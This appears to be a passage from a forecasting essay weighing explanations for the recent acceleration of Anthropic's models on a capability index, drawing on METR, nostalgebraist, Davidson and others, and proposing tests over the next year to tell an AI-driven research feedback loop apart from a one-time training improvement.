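Anthropic may have sped up for a reason that will not repeat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and then stayed about constant. Nobody credited that to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

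This explanation fits the fact that each company sped up only once. If companies had benefited first from reasoning and then from AI agents, we might expect at least one to have doubled its pace twice by now. METR thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025 and that AI matters more now. If that is right and the index has risen in a straight line since October 2025, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded. That coincidence is possible, and a year of noisy scores might hide some unevenness, but a single lasting change in training would explain a straight line more simply.

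METR has seen evidence that might rule this out but cannot publish it. Its staff studied training data and compute that nostalgebraist has never seen, which gives readers who trust METR's judgement a reason to favour its account. That reason is weaker than it would be if the evidence were public, because METR says everyone was unsure how to interpret it.

In the spring, when the evidence for an acceleration came mostly from Claude Mythos, Todd suggested other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors, or it might have spent unusually heavily on one round of training. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, and a company cannot multiply its spending like that every few months. The spending explanation is weaker now, because METR found that compute growth did not explain the faster pace and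 because newer models have kept up that pace.

Ramez Naam questions what the scores mean, arguing that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks. If he is right, AECI could similarly rise twice as fast while the ability to do open-ended research rose much less. METR's estimate would then be a poor guide to the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to choose its own problems, though the estimate could still be correct for the well-specified tasks to which METR limits it.

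Davidson, whose simple model is one of the six methods, accepts that AI has sped up research. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he updates strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which better models add research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models.

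METR's report is strong evidence for the first link. On the second, a doubling of speed without a matching increase in compute rules out the view that scarce chips already hold researchers back severely. Davidson never found that version the most plausible, and a shortage could still appear later, when there is far more AI labour for the same number of chips. Some of the best improvements may also work only in ever larger models. On the third link, he thinks anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration must conclude that the same effort now produces more progress, as happened with reinforcement learning. That would also help a future loop, so the sceptic's explanation lowers the estimate of AI's current effect but raises the estimate of its potential effect after automation.

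### What the next year could show

The simplest test is whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising. The next table gives the gain on AECI if the pace returns to 15 points a year, holds at 29, or rises smoothly by another factor of 1.9 over the year.

| Pace over the next year | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Holds at the present rate | 14.5 points | 29 points |
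| Keeps accelerating | 17 points | 41 points |

A return to the old rate would be visible by spring. Distinguishing a steady pace from an accelerating one would take longer, because the two differ by less than three points after six months. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing a difference of 1.6 or 1.7 points even between an early and a later version of what is probably the same model. The gap should be clear after a year, when it would be 12 points, but the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably have arrived by then on the AI Futures Project's dates.

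A steady 29 points a year would be the hardest result to interpret, because it could have two explanations. It would follow from nostalgebraist's explanation, but it could also come from a loop in which AI's growing help only just keeps up with ideas getting harder to find, as in Cotra's calculation. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether labour uplift was still rising. If uplift rose a lot and progress did not speed up, something else, most likely compute, would be holding progress back. If uplift stayed flat and progress continued at the same pace, the cause would probably be a better way of training models.

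Other companies provide a cleaner comparison. OpenAI already had its gain from reasoning in 2024, so a second acceleration there while its staff rely on agents would be hard to attribute to late adoption of reasoning. The evidence for a feedback loop would be stronger still if OpenAI's training compute had grown no faster than usual. A loop becomes less likely if Anthropic stays faster than before while competitors with similar agents do not speed up.

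Anthropic could settle some questions now. Kwa could make a much better estimate if the company published how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code is useful. Publishing its compute growth by quarter would let outsiders check whether spending explains the faster pace, though competitors would learn from it too. METR could also repeat its assessment with the same tests and method, so that a change in the estimate would reflect a change in the models.

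Tests of research judgement would be the most relevant to the forecasts. Scores on well-specified benchmarks may keep rising even if AI cannot decide what is worth studying. A more useful study would track research directions that people funded, and compare how often those proposed by AI and those proposed by people led to better models. Small projects could produce results within a year. If AI's proposals did as well as those of good human researchers, a shortage of computing power would be the main remaining reason to expect a long delay after programming is automated.
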